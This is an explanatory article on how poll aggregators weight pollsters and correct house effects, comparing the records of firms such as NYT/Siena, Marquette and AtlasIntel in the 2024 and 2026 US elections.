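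Silver Bulletin's average missed the national House vote by about 5 points. So did the mean of the three averages Keeter used in his review of the 2026 polls, which came from RealClearPolitics, Silver Bulletin and FiftyPlusOne. RealClearPolitics is the useful comparison because it has traditionally averaged polls without weighting them by past accuracy. Barnett and Sarfati, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, found that its state averages for presidential elections did surprisingly well, as did individual state polls.

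Forecasting models offer another comparison, though a messy one. Reuning and Dooley (2024) described Decision Desk HQ as an exception among that year's forecasters because it fitted a smooth curve to the polls without weighting them by 538's ratings. Of the 2026 forecasts that Morris compared, Decision Desk HQ's was the least confident that Democrats would win the House, and Silver Bulletin's was one of the most confident. Forecasters also differ in how they use economic data and how much polling error they allow for, so the gap can't be attributed to ratings.

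Some aggregators also correct each firm's house effect, which can matter more than the weights. Silver Bulletin may remove nearly all of the lean of a firm that polls constantly, but only a small fraction for one that has polled once or twice. If Rasmussen's House polls are usually 3 points more Republican than the average, Silver Bulletin will move them most of the way back to the average. That correction would have removed much of Rasmussen's error in 2026, but also most of the lean that made its 2024 House poll exactly right. If AtlasIntel's earlier polls had shown the same lean as its 2026 poll, the 14.1-point Democratic lead in that poll would also have moved down towards the leads in other polls.

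Silver Bulletin gives highly rated firms more weight in setting the "true north" towards which it adjusts other firms' polls. If the highly rated firms err in the same direction one year, the adjustment spreads their error to the other polls.

### Which firms have the best records?

The New York Times/Siena poll has the strongest claim to consistent accuracy, despite a weak year in 2024. 538 gave it an A+ in 2021 and ranked it the most accurate pollster in the country in January 2024. Nate Silver still had it among his top firms in January 2026, and it came first in Newsweek's ranking that November.

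The Washington Post ranked first in the January 2026 ratings. Its polls with ABC News were rated A+ in 2021 and three stars in 2024, and it did well in the 2024 election. Its 2026 Kansas poll overstated Adam Hamilton's lead by 3.6 points. Marquette ranked second in Silver Bulletin's last two annual updates and has been in the top ten of either 538's or Silver's ratings every year since 2019. But much of Marquette's record comes from Wisconsin, so it is weaker evidence of how accurate its polls would be elsewhere.

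AtlasIntel is harder to classify. Silver Bulletin rated it the best pollster after the 2024 election, but by January 2026, after its 13-point miss in New Jersey, the Washington Post had replaced it at the top. AtlasIntel then did very well in the November elections. Selzer was rated at or near the top for years but has stopped polling elections.

The 2021, 2024 and 2026 ratings reuse most of the same old polls, so a firm that tops several of them has not passed several independent tests. The November 2026 results were new evidence and favorable to Times/Siena, but they cover only six correlated races.

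We can reasonably estimate a good firm's advantage by assuming its own errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, compared with 4 points for an ordinary firm.

| Shared error | Ordinary firm's average miss | Good firm's average miss | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 3.5 points | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

If the polls had no shared error, the good firm would come closer to the result than the ordinary one in about 59 percent of races. In a year like 2026, that figure would be lower, and the good firm's average miss would be larger than the ordinary firm's in a year with no shared error.
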